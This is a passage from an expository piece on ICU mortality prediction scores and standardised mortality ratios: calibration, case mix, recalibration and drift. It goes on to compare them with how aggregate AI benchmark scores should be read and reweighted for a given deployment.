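The score still ranks every high-risk patient above every low-risk patient, so its AUC does not reveal the error. A unit with 50 high-risk and 50 low-risk patients would have 30 deaths against a predicted 42.5, a ratio of 0.71. If the score had instead predicted 15% for low-risk patients, it would have overestimated both risks by half, and all three units would have had a ratio of 0.67. Refitting the equation to predict 50% instead of 75% for high-risk patients would also remove the difference between the units' ratios.

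The example is close to what Poncet and colleagues found in Europe, where SAPS II overestimated risk far more for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones. That error makes units with very sick patients look better than they are. In the data from Moser and colleagues, SAPS II would instead favor units with low-risk patients, because actual deaths were about 0.2 times the prediction in the lowest-risk tenth of patients and 0.6 times in the highest. A unit with average results would have had a ratio of about 0.2 if it took only the lowest-risk patients and 0.6 if it took only the sickest.

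Real units treat a mixture of patients, so the distortion is usually much smaller. Its size depends on how much the score's errors vary from one kind of patient to another and how much the units' patients differ. *ICU Management & Practice* calls comparisons of the ratio questionable when the score is poorly calibrated and the units also differ greatly in case mix.

Errors can also cluster by diagnosis rather than by level of risk. *Assessment of prediction of mortality by using the APACHE II* traced a difference in ratios between two hospitals to chronically ill patients treated by the blood, cancer and liver services, who were more common at one hospital. Among all other patients, including everyone who had surgery, the hospitals did not differ. The researchers suggested that APACHE II had failed to measure something about the chronically ill patients' diseases, and advised examining case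 mix in detail before blaming the quality of care.

### Each unit's own patients, or one common set

Even a score with correct probabilities can rank equally good units differently, because the ratio adjusts for case mix by indirect standardisation. It compares how many of a unit's patients died with how many would have died at the reference death rates. Direct standardisation instead applies the unit's own death rates for each type of patient to a common set of patients used for every unit.

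Suppose the reference death rates are 10% for low-risk patients and 50% for high-risk patients. In each of two units, 5% of low-risk patients and 50% of high-risk patients die. The units differ only in how many patients of each type they treat. For the direct method, the common set in the table has 50 patients of each type.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 80 | 20 |
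| High-risk patients | 20 | 80 |
| Observed deaths | 4 + 10 = 14 | 1 + 40 = 41 |
| Expected deaths at reference rates | 8 + 10 = 18 | 2 + 40 = 42 |
| **Ratio, indirect method** | **0.78** | **0.98** |
| Deaths in the common set at the unit's own rates | 2.5 + 25 = 27.5 | 2.5 + 25 = 27.5 |
| Deaths in the common set at reference rates | 5 + 25 = 30 | 5 + 25 = 30 |
| **Ratio, direct method** | **0.92** | **0.92** |

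A patient of either type has the same chance of survival in both units, but only the direct method gives the units the same result. The indirect ratio is an average of the ratios for each type of patient (here 0.5 for low risk and 1.0 for high risk), weighted by each type's share of the unit's expected deaths. Low-risk patients account for 8 of the 18 expected deaths in the first unit but only 2 of 42 in the second, so their good results lower the first unit's ratio much more.

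In symbols, if a unit has *n* patients of type *s*, of whom a proportion *p* die where the reference rate is *e*, then:

ratio = Σ nₛpₛ / Σ nₛeₛ = Σ wₛ × (pₛ/eₛ), with wₛ = nₛeₛ / Σ nₛeₛ

If pₛ/eₛ is the same for every type of patient, the weights make no difference and the ratio is fair whatever the case mix. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) cites this condition, called proportionality, as a requirement for valid comparisons. The formula also covers the earlier example, where pₛ/eₛ was 1.0 for one type of patient and 0.67 for the other because the score was wrong. Refitting the score can fix that problem, but it can't fix the present one, where pₛ/eₛ varies because the units really are better with some patients than with others.

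Roessler and colleagues quote the statistician Udny Yule, who wrote in 1934 that indirect standardisation "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". A ratio of 0.78 is a sound comparison between the first unit and the reference rates for that unit's mix of patients, but it is not safe to compare it with a different unit's 0.98.

The ratio can even make a worse unit look better. In an example from Roessler and colleagues, scaled up here, hospitals A and B each treat 100 patients of type 1 and lose 10. Hospital A also treats 100 patients of type 2 and loses 20, while hospital B treats 300 and loses 45. Hospital B is equally good with type 1 and better with type 2, where its death rate is 15% against 20% at hospital A. If the reference death rates are 20% for type 1 and 10% for type 2, hospital A has 30 deaths and 30 expected, a ratio of 1.00. Hospital B has 55 deaths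 and 50 expected, a ratio of 1.10, so it looks worse.

A further problem arises when the reference rates come from the same units being compared, as they do if a programme refits a score to its own members. A large or specialised unit then helps to set its own standard. In another example from Roessler and colleagues, one hospital treats all 100 patients of a certain type, so its death rate for them is also the expected rate. It does badly with its other patients. The hospital's overall ratio is 1.29 if 10% of the special group die, but 1.06 if all of them die, because the extra 90 deaths are added to both the observed and the expected total, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

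These are constructed cases, and real differences can be much smaller. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) built an example in which two identical hospitals get ratios of 1.36 and 0.61. They then used whole-hospital data from 61 Dutch hospitals to recalculate each hospital's ratio as if it had the average share of urgent admissions. No hospital moved more than five places in the ranking, and none changed its classification as better than expected, worse than expected or neither.

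Chronic illness mattered more. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the results as if every hospital had the average mix of patients by number and severity of existing diseases, ten hospitals moved more than five places in the ranking. One went from 23rd to 57th as its ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.23. They changed one characteristic at a time and tested only two of the nine in the model, so the full effect of case mix could be larger.

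Direct standardisation would avoid the problem, but it needs a reliable death rate for each type of patient in each unit, and with many variables there are too many types for this. If a unit had only five patients of one type, there may have been no deaths among them, and the estimated death rate for that type would then be zero. If it had no such patients, there would be no rate to apply. Pouw and colleagues suggest comparing hospitals within groups that treat similar patients, such as small regional hospitals or large teaching hospitals. This reduces the distortion without requiring a death rate for every type.

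### Poor care and thorough records both raise the score

So far we have assumed that the facts about each patient are correct and independent of the unit. In practice, the unit's care can change them. For example, poor care on the first day can raise a patient's SAPS II risk, which intensive care researchers call the Boyd and Grounds effect.

The 66-year-old with pneumonia in the earlier example had a SAPS II risk of 4.7% if stable and 24.7% after a bad first day. Suppose two units each admit 100 such patients. One treats them promptly, all remain stable, and 4 die. The other is slow, 30 deteriorate, and 8 die. SAPS II predicts 4.7 deaths in the prompt unit and 10.7 in the slow one, so the ratios of observed to predicted deaths are 0.86 and 0.75. A lower ratio is supposed to indicate better care, so the slow unit is rated higher even though twice as many of its patients died and both units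 admitted similar patients.

The shorter window of SAPS 3 limits this, but care before admission can still affect the measurements. If an emergency department stabilises patients first, they reach the ICU with better blood pressure and a lower predicted risk, which raises the ICU's ratio. This effect is called lead-time bias. In *The effect of lead time bias on severity of illness scoring*, Tunnell, Millar and Smith added data from before ICU admission to the records of 76 patients. Predicted risk rose significantly with all three scores they tested, including SAPS II. *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay* (2022) raises the same concern about hospitals that stabilise patients in different places.

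A score that uses the worst value also rises when staff take measurements more often, because there are more values to choose from. In *Sampling rate causes bias in APACHE II and SAPS II scores*, Suistomaa, Kari and Ruokonen scored the same 69 emergency patients in different ways. With hourly notes by nurses and blood tests only when doctors wanted them, the average SAPS II risk was 23%. With automatic readings every two minutes and blood tests every two hours, it was 31%. The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.53 to 0.41, although the patients and their care were the same.

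Missing data have a related effect because scoring systems usually treat a missing measurement as normal. Incomplete records therefore make patients look healthier and the unit look worse. According to *ICU Management & Practice*, the odds of death in Finnish ICUs, adjusted for severity, were 24% lower in 2005–2008 than in 2001–2004. More complete records and automatic data collection explained a fifth of that apparent improvement. Units that switched early had an advantage over those that still used paper, but the ranking might have stayed the same if every unit had switched at once.

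Staff can also record patients as sicker than they are, which is known as upcoding. In SAPS II, the most severe level of coma adds 26 points, so if someone wrongly records it for a sedated patient with 40 points, the predicted risk rises from 25% to 78%. Two such patients add more than one death to the unit's expected total. An honest misunderstanding of the rules for sedated patients has the same effect on the ratio as deliberate manipulation. *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care* describes a similar problem in whole-hospital ratios, which can rise or fall depending on how staff code illnesses that patients already had and complications that arose in hospital.

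Transfers can also distort the count of deaths, because patients who move to another hospital count as survivors of the first even if they die soon afterwards. *ICU Management & Practice* therefore recommends counting deaths up to a fixed date, preferably six or twelve months after admission, wherever a programme can follow patients that long.

### Should anyone still use the ratio?

Defenders of the ratio accept most of these problems and argue for limited use. The Finnish and Norwegian programmes treat a persistent difference between units as a reason to look more closely, and acknowledge that the cause may not be quality. *Routine use of administrative data for safety and quality purposes* likewise recommends whole-hospital ratios as screening tools, not as definitive measures of quality.

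Critics doubt that the ratio can even pick out the right hospitals. *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care* cites a US study of 83 hospitals that compared four common methods of adjustment. One method classified 28 hospitals as having more deaths than expected in 2006, but 12 of them had fewer than expected under at least one of the other methods. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* reports very little correlation between these ratios and measured quality of care. It objects to the claim, based on such a ratio, that poor care at Mid Staffordshire hospital in England caused 400 excess deaths.

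The two sides are closer than this suggests, since critics of the Mid Staffordshire figure object only to using mortality rates to manage performance, not to collecting them. A high ratio can reasonably prompt a unit to check its records, its transfers and its results at each level of risk before anyone draws conclusions about its care. But screening may miss a unit whose poor early care has raised its predicted deaths, because these checks begin only after a ratio looks bad.

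## How is a score fitted to a given patient group, and how long does the fit last?

In an earlier example, a score was right about patients with a 10% risk of dying but gave 75% to patients whose true risk was 50%, which made two equally good units look different. Researchers can correct such a score using the outcomes of recent patients. Intensive care papers call this customisation, and statisticians call it recalibration or updating. The corrections range from changing a single number in the equation to building a larger model. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, concludes that simple corrections are often enough when the new patients differ little from the original ones, but larger differences may call for more extensive changes.

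### Changing the equation but keeping the points

The smallest repair, an intercept shift, adds the same constant to every patient's logit:

logit(new) = a + logit(old)

Refitting requires only each patient's old prediction and whether the patient died. The logit is the logarithm of the odds (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving), so adding a constant to it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

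An intercept shift can't repair the score in the example. Lowering the high-risk patients' predicted risk from 75% to 50% means cutting their odds to a third, from 3:1 to 1:1. The same shift also cuts the low-risk patients' odds to a third, so their predicted risk drops from a correct 10% to 3.6%.

A smaller shift would at least get the total right. For 50 patients of each type, it would predict risks of 4.4% and 55.6%, which give the correct total of 30 deaths. But a unit with only low-risk patients would then have an observed-to-expected ratio of about 2.3, and a unit with only high-risk patients would have 0.9. Without the shift, their ratios were 1.0 and 0.67, so the shift would make two equally good units look more different.

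The next repair also changes the slope, b, which controls how far apart the predictions are:

logit(new) = a + b × logit(old)

The logit of 10% is −2.197, and it has to stay there. The logit of 75% is 1.099, and it has to become 0, the logit of 50%. This gives two equations:

a − 2.197b = −2.197

a + 1.099b = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3.296b = 2.197, so b is 2/3 and a is −0.73. An old prediction of 50% has a logit of 0, so its new logit is −0.73 and its new risk is about 32%. The table compares this refit with the intercept shift that brings 75% down to 50%.

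| Old prediction | Intercept shift only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 32% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 68% |

The example gives the true risk at only two points, so the new predictions at other points could still be wrong. With real data, researchers choose the a and b that best fit the outcomes of all the patients, often thousands.

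*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that neither repair changes the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same. This holds as long as b is positive. If b were 0, every patient would get the same risk, and if it were negative, the ranking would reverse.

A refit in Norway produced numbers close to those in the example. *A calibration study of SAPS II with Norwegian intensive care registry data* (Haaland, Lindemark and colleagues, 2014) used 30,712 patients from 2008 to 2010, fitting the new equation on two thirds of them and testing it on the rest. In the test patients, the values that best corrected the original SAPS II were a = −0.75 and b = 0.74. An original prediction of 75% therefore corresponded to a risk of about 52%, and one of 10% to about 9%.

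For their new equation, Haaland and colleagues re-estimated all three numbers in the SAPS II formula, which allows a little more flexibility than a and b but still uses only the total score:

logit = −9.0917 + 0.0325 × score + 1.6698 × ln(score + 1)

The ratio of observed to predicted deaths in the test patients rose from 0.73 to 0.99. The AUC was 0.83 before and after.

Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality prediction using SAPS II*, had earlier done the same with 77,490 admissions to 106 French ICUs in 1998 and 1999. They fitted the equation on half the admissions and tested it on the other half, where the ratio rose from 0.84 to 1.01 and the AUC stayed at 0.858. The table shows the risk each equation gives for the same SAPS II score.

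| SAPS II score | Original equation | French refit | Norwegian refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| 70 | 84% | 68% | 57% |

The imaginary 66-year-old with pneumonia and 40 points would have a predicted risk of 25%, 20% or 17%, depending on the equation. The three equations nearly agree at 20 points and differ most for the sickest patients, so shifting the intercept alone would not have been enough in either country.

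### When the average is right but some groups are wrong

An equation that uses only the total score has to treat all patients with the same score alike. The Norwegian results show the consequence.

| Patients in the Norwegian test group | Ratio, original equation | Ratio, refitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Aged 40–59 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Aged 70–79 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Aged 80 and over | 0.93 | 1.26 |
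| Less than a day in the ICU | 0.94 | 1.25 |

The refit raised the ratio by 33% to 38% in every group, so the groups remained about as far apart as before. The predictions became worse for patients aged 80 and over, who made up 19% of the test group. The original equation had been nearly right for them because its general overestimate happened to offset the small number of points it gives for old age.

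Drug overdoses caused a similar problem in France. Overdose patients can arrive deeply unconscious, which adds many points to their score, but most recover. The ratio for these patients was 0.21 with the original equation and only 0.25 after the refit. They made up 12% of admissions overall, but their share ranged from 0% to 40% across units, so a unit with many of them would look better than it was.

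One remedy is to re-estimate the points for each variable, as Poncet and colleagues did, finding that AIDS and coma should now get fewer points. Intensive care researchers call this second-level customisation, while first-level customisation changes only the equation. Giving more points for old age could correct the predictions for the Norwegian age groups. Re-estimating the points can also change the ranking of patients, since two patients with the same original score may get different new ones.

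Reweighting requires each patient's individual measurements, not only the total score, and the French database did not routinely hold them. It also requires estimating more numbers. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, shifting the intercept required estimating one number, changing the intercept and slope required two, and a full refit required 15. With too few patients, a full refit will partly fit chance patterns, and its predictions for new patients will be too extreme. One safeguard is a closed testing procedure, a series of statistical tests that selects a larger update only if the data clearly support it.

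Experts differ on when to reweight. Moreno, Arias López and Finazzi (2026), in *The customization of general outcome prediction models*, recommend changing only the equation when calibration is the problem, and reweighting when the score ranks patients poorly, which they consider rare. Haaland and colleagues would also reweight when the score fits subgroups poorly. The Norwegian results support this view, because the score ranked patients well (AUC 0.83) but the refitted equation still gave inaccurate risks for the oldest patients.

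Le Gall and colleagues instead added six variables to the SAPS II total: age, sex, days in hospital before intensive care, location before admission, whether the patient was a medical case, and drug overdose. SAPS II already included age, so adding it again in effect changed its weight. The AUC rose from 0.858 to 0.879, and the ratio was not significantly different from 1 in any subgroup they examined. But they defined these subgroups by the same six variables, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the score fits other kinds of patients.

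The larger model also changed which units had a ratio significantly different from 1. Of 97 ICUs, seven had such a ratio only with the refitted equation, and three only with the larger model. Le Gall and colleagues left out all diagnoses except overdose, partly because they wanted to evaluate care for particular diseases. If a model includes a variable for pancreatitis, for example, fitting it pulls the average ratio for pancreatitis patients towards 1, even if their care is poor throughout the country.

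### How to check the fit

Van Calster and colleagues describe four increasingly strict standards of calibration in their 2019 article. The least strict, mean calibration, requires the average predicted risk to match the overall death rate. The intercept shift in the example meets this standard because it correctly predicted 30 deaths, although the predicted risk is wrong for both types of patient.

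Weak calibration also requires a slope of 1. To measure the slope, researchers fit the equation with a and b to the outcomes of new patients. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Apart from any overall error in level, they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together. The slope for SAPS II in Norway was 0.74 with the original equation and 0.92 with the refitted one.

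Moderate calibration means that predictions match death rates at every level of risk. Researchers check this with a calibration curve, which plots observed death rates against predicted risks and lies on the diagonal when the two agree. The curve can reveal errors that the intercept and slope miss, such as predictions that are too high in the middle of the range but accurate at both ends. For such a curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who died and 200 who survived.

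Strong calibration means that the predicted risk is right for every possible combination of the variables. Van Calster and colleagues call this goal utopian. Even if each of the 17 variables in SAPS II had only two possible values, there would be 131,072 combinations, about ten times the number of patients in its reference population. Researchers can instead compare observed and predicted deaths in a few important subgroups, such as the age groups in Norway.

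Many intensive care studies rely instead on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the goodness-of-fit test mentioned earlier. It adds up one term for each risk group, of which there are usually ten:

(observed deaths − expected deaths)² / (N × p × (1 − p))

Here N is the number of patients in the group and p is their average predicted risk. A large total gives a low P value.

The test result depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose the predicted risk in one group is 20% and the actual death rate is 22%. With 100 patients, the group's term in the test statistic is (22 − 20)² / 16 = 0.25, which is negligible. With 10,000 patients, the same error of two percentage points gives (2,200 − 2,000)² / 1,600 = 25, which is enough for the score to fail the test.

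The refitted Norwegian equation failed the test (P = 0.005) in 10,237 patients despite its ratio of 0.99. In a small study, by contrast, a badly calibrated score can pass. The P value also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low, or by how much. For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the test. One alternative is the calibration belt, a calibration curve with a margin of uncertainty around it, which shows the levels of risk where the predictions are clearly wrong.

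### How long does the fit last?

An equation made for a region can become less accurate there than a general one, as happened with SAPS 3 in Brazil. Moralez, Rabello and colleagues (2017), in *External validation of SAPS 3 and MPM0-III scores in 48,816 patients*, tested two SAPS 3 equations on patients who entered 72 Brazilian ICUs in 2013. Of these patients, 16.5% died in hospital. The equation for Central and South America predicted 21.7%, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.75. The global equation predicted 16.4%, a ratio of 1.00. The AUC was 0.85 for both.

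The global equation's success was partly a coincidence. In 2002, it had predicted too few deaths in Central and South America, where observed deaths were 1.30 times the predicted number. Moralez and colleagues suggest that better care had since reduced mortality among patients with the same scores, which would have brought the region closer to the global average of 2002. The sample also differed from the original one, since 45 of the 50 hospitals were private. Neither equation was accurate in the public hospitals.

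By 2022 the global equation no longer fitted either. *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* (Soares, Borges and colleagues, 2026) studied 262,198 patients who entered 177 ICUs in Brazil and Uruguay in 2022 and 2023. The global equation predicted that 19.0% would die, and 16.4% did, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.86. An equation refitted on a Brazilian registry gave a ratio of 0.98. Both equations had an AUC of 0.841. For a patient with 50 points, the predicted risk of death is 15% with the refitted equation, 17% with the global one and 24% with the regional one.

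The new equation's developers fitted it to data from 2023 and 2024. The test that gave the ratio of 0.98 partly overlapped that period and may have included some of the same patients, so the ratio doesn't show how long the fit will last. Moreno and colleagues approve of the refit but note that Soares and colleagues did not fully check how well it fits different kinds of patients.

Calibration usually deteriorates faster than ranking. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 British and Irish operations between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37, but the AUC showed no systematic decline.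 Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as surgery and anaesthesia improved.

A score's ranking of patients can also get worse. *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II* found a small but statistically significant drop in the AUC of SAPS II compared with the original study. Changing only the equation cannot reverse such a drop.

In a Polish study, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors in the overall level of risk from errors in the weights of the variables. They divided 25,344 ICU admissions from 2010 to 2020 into five consecutive periods. They fitted a model to the earlier periods, tested it on the next one, and repeated this until they reached the last. The calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19, and the AUC did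 not decline. But in the last period the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die in the ICU, and 40.5% did.

Shifting the intercept would correct most of that error. The weights still worked surprisingly well, given that the link between death and 22 of the 48 patient characteristics had changed over the decade. Liberski and colleagues suggest that these changes partly cancelled each other out. The test in the last period was also fairly easy, because the model had used data up to the end of the previous period. In Norway, SAPS II was nearly 20 years old and came from other countries, and its slope was wrong as well.

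Other medical models drift in similar ways. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) compared weekly retraining with none. The average gap between predicted and observed admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examined an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. Its performance worsened between 2016 and 2021, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, and this drift also shifted a palliative care quality measure that depended on the algorithm.

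Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all, because patients, measurements and treatments differ between places and change over time. They cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 patient groups in 16 countries. The average ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65, but the plausible range for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model therefore could not know in advance whether it would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or about half as many.

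Using a model can make it less accurate. If doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer of them die than the model predicted. Refitting the model on these outcomes would lower the predicted risk of the patients who need the extra treatment.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it and then monitoring it. A single ICU may find this difficult. The typical unit in the 2013 Brazilian study had 517 patients, of whom about 85 would have died at the average death rate. At that pace, the unit would need more than two years to reach the 200 deaths suggested for a calibration curve. By then SAPS II could be due for refitting, since Haaland and colleagues cite advice to refit it every two to three years. Registries can pool data from many units and refit much sooner. According to Moreno and colleagues, most large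 registries adjust their equations using the previous year's data but usually do not publish the adjusted equations.

Frequent refitting hides general progress. Suppose mortality falls by 10% in a year among patients with the same scores. With the old equation, the average ratio of observed to predicted deaths drops from 1.0 to 0.9, but after a refit it returns to 1.0. A unit that started at 1.0 and made no progress stays there with the old equation but rises to 1.11 with the new one. The old equation is therefore useful for tracking whether care has improved since the reference period, and the new one for comparing a unit with others today.

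Soares and colleagues warn that results from their refitted equation are no longer comparable with those from other registries. But the refit leaves the SAPS 3 points unchanged, so a registry that stores them can calculate both ratios.

### What a calibrated risk means for one patient

A patient's predicted risk depends on which facts the model uses. Suppose the refitted French equation gives a 20% risk of dying to a patient who has taken a drug overdose. About 20 of every 100 French patients with that score died, so the prediction is right for the group. But deaths among overdose patients were only a quarter of the number predicted. If that ratio held at this level of risk, about 5% would be a better estimate once we know about the overdose. Knowing the drug and the dose might change the estimate again.

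Calibration also can't show how much the outcome depends on chance. If 20 of 100 patients with a predicted 20% risk of death die, all 100 may have had a one in five chance of dying. Or 20 may have had untreatable injuries while the other 80 were never in danger. The prediction is equally well calibrated in both cases, but in the second a better test could have identified the 20 who would die.

Haaland and colleagues also consider severity scores unsuitable for predicting one person's survival, but they think a refitted score can inform clinical decisions if doctors use it with caution and judgement. For instance, a doctor could start from the predicted risk and adjust it for factors the score leaves out.

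One patient's death or survival can't show that a predicted 20% risk of death was wrong. Even a group of 100 patients is a weak test, because if each had a true risk of 20%, between about 12 and 28 would die in 95% of such groups.

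## What does an aggregate AI benchmark score estimate?

An aggregate AI benchmark score is an average of marks on a fixed list of tasks, so it directly estimates only how often a model would succeed if it attempted the same tasks again. Researchers convert intensive care severity scores into probabilities of death using an equation fitted to recorded deaths, but AI benchmark scores usually have no such equation.

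A deployment has other tasks in other proportions. Suppose we sort all tasks into types, and a model succeeds at a proportion pₛ of the tasks of type *s*. If wₛ is that type's share of the benchmark and vₛ is its share of the deployment, then:

benchmark score = Σ wₛpₛ

success rate in the deployment = Σ vₛpₛ

Both sums use the same success rates and differ only in their weights, which come from the test's case mix in one sum and the deployment's in the other.

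The law firm from the earlier example is choosing between two models. Both score 80% on a test with 60 questions about points of law and 40 contract reviews.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on questions of law | 90% | 70% |
| Success on contract reviews | 65% | 95% |
| **Benchmark** (60% questions, 40% reviews) | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Law firm** (10% questions, 90% reviews) | **67.5%** | **92.5%** |
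| **Legal helpline** (90% questions, 10% reviews) | **87.5%** | **72.5%** |

Anyone who reads the score as a success rate would expect either model to fail on one request in five. At the law firm, Model X would fail on about one in three and Model Y on about one in thirteen. The helpline, however, should choose Model X. This difference is visible in the results for each type of task but not in the average.

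If one model is at least as good as another at every type of task, its overall success rate is at least as high under any weights. The benchmark then ranks the two models correctly for every deployment where their success rates on each type of task hold. But each model's overall failure rate still depends on the weights.

### Reweighting a score

The law firm could sort a sample of its own requests by type and weight the test results by each type's share of the sample. This works only if the test items resemble the firm's real tasks and a model performs consistently within each type.

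Model Y's 95% on contracts could hide a weakness on long ones. Perhaps 36 of the 40 test contracts were short, and Model Y got all of those right but only two of the four long ones. If half of the firm's contracts are long, Model Y succeeds on 75% of the firm's contracts, and its overall failure rate in the firm is 25.5% instead of 7.5%. Scoring short and long contracts separately would correct the estimate, but the test included only four long contracts, and two successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

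Items can also differ from real tasks in ways that reweighting cannot correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the results would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed for the purpose. Only 17.1% selected any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a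 more realistic setting. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

Some newer tests are closer to real work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, describes one called AA-Briefcase in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It is a set of multi-week business projects with thousands of files. But the AI agent cannot use the internet or ask anyone a question, while a deployed assistant might be able to do both.

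### Is the model the hospital or the patient?

There are two ways to compare an AI benchmark with an intensive care score, and they lead to different conclusions.

We can compare a model to an ICU, its tasks to patients and a failed task to a death. On a fixed test, every model treats the same patients, so the test resembles direct standardisation, which applies each unit's death rates to a common set of patients. Two hospitals cannot treat the same patient for the same illness, so researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared elsewhere. An AI evaluator can run every model on every item, which gives a fair comparison on those items without calibrated risks.

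Alternatively, we can treat the model as a patient, its benchmark score as the severity score, and failure in use as the outcome. We then need records from deployments to find out how often models with a given score fail. Suppose 200 law firms each record the score of the model they use and the share of requests it gets wrong. If firms whose models score about 90% find that 25% of requests go wrong, then the calibrated risk for that score in firms like these is 25%, even though the models get only about 10% of the benchmark wrong.

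Doctors are less likely to make this mistake because severity points don't look like probabilities. For example, a SAPS 3 score of 50 corresponds to a 17% risk of death under the global equation. A benchmark score already has a percent sign, so readers can easily subtract it from 100 and treat the remainder as a risk. Reweighting makes that figure a more plausible prediction, but checking whether it is calibrated requires recorded failures.

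### Indices that combine many tests

Many headline scores are averages of scores from several benchmarks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combined nine benchmarks, with knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each counting for 25%.

Some parts of the index are not success rates. AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, is included as an Elo rating, which depends on how a model's work compares with that of other models. To put the rating on the same scale as the other parts, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 therefore counts as 50%, but this does not mean the model completed half of the tasks.

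The index also changes when its publisher replaces the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version with 57 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By the end of September 2026 it had 30 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Someone who read the index as a success rate would conclude that the model's risk of failure had risen from 43% to 70%. Tests that made up 54% of the index's weight in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) were gone by November.

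A high overall score doesn't guarantee a good result on any one kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the leading model in late October came first on four of the nine tests, but not in coding or knowledge work. A new version can also improve overall while getting worse at a particular job. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than the previous version on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents.

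An ordinary average also requires every model to take the same tests, and often they have not. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets around this by estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. It can therefore place people who sat different exams on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation is:

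predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that turns a logit into a probability in the SAPS scores. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, it predicts 4% and 50%. The same gap in capability produces a predicted difference of 10 percentage points on one test and 46 on the other, so we can't convert a capability figure into a success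 rate without specifying the test.

The equation also shows what it would take to use such an index as a risk estimate. Written with logits, it becomes:

logit(success) = −αD + α × C

This equation has the same form as the recalibration equation in intensive care, a + b × logit(old), with capability in place of the old prediction. To find the success rate in a law firm, someone would have to estimate the difficulty and slope of the firm's work, as Norwegian researchers estimated a and b for their patients. That requires results for more than one model, from the firm or others like it, because a single model's success rate cannot determine two unknowns.

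Even then, the prediction would assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true and say they made the assumption for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their equation explained on average 71% of the variation between models. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A firm that works mainly in one such speciality could therefore find that two models with the same capability score fail at quite different rates.

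### Predicting one test from another

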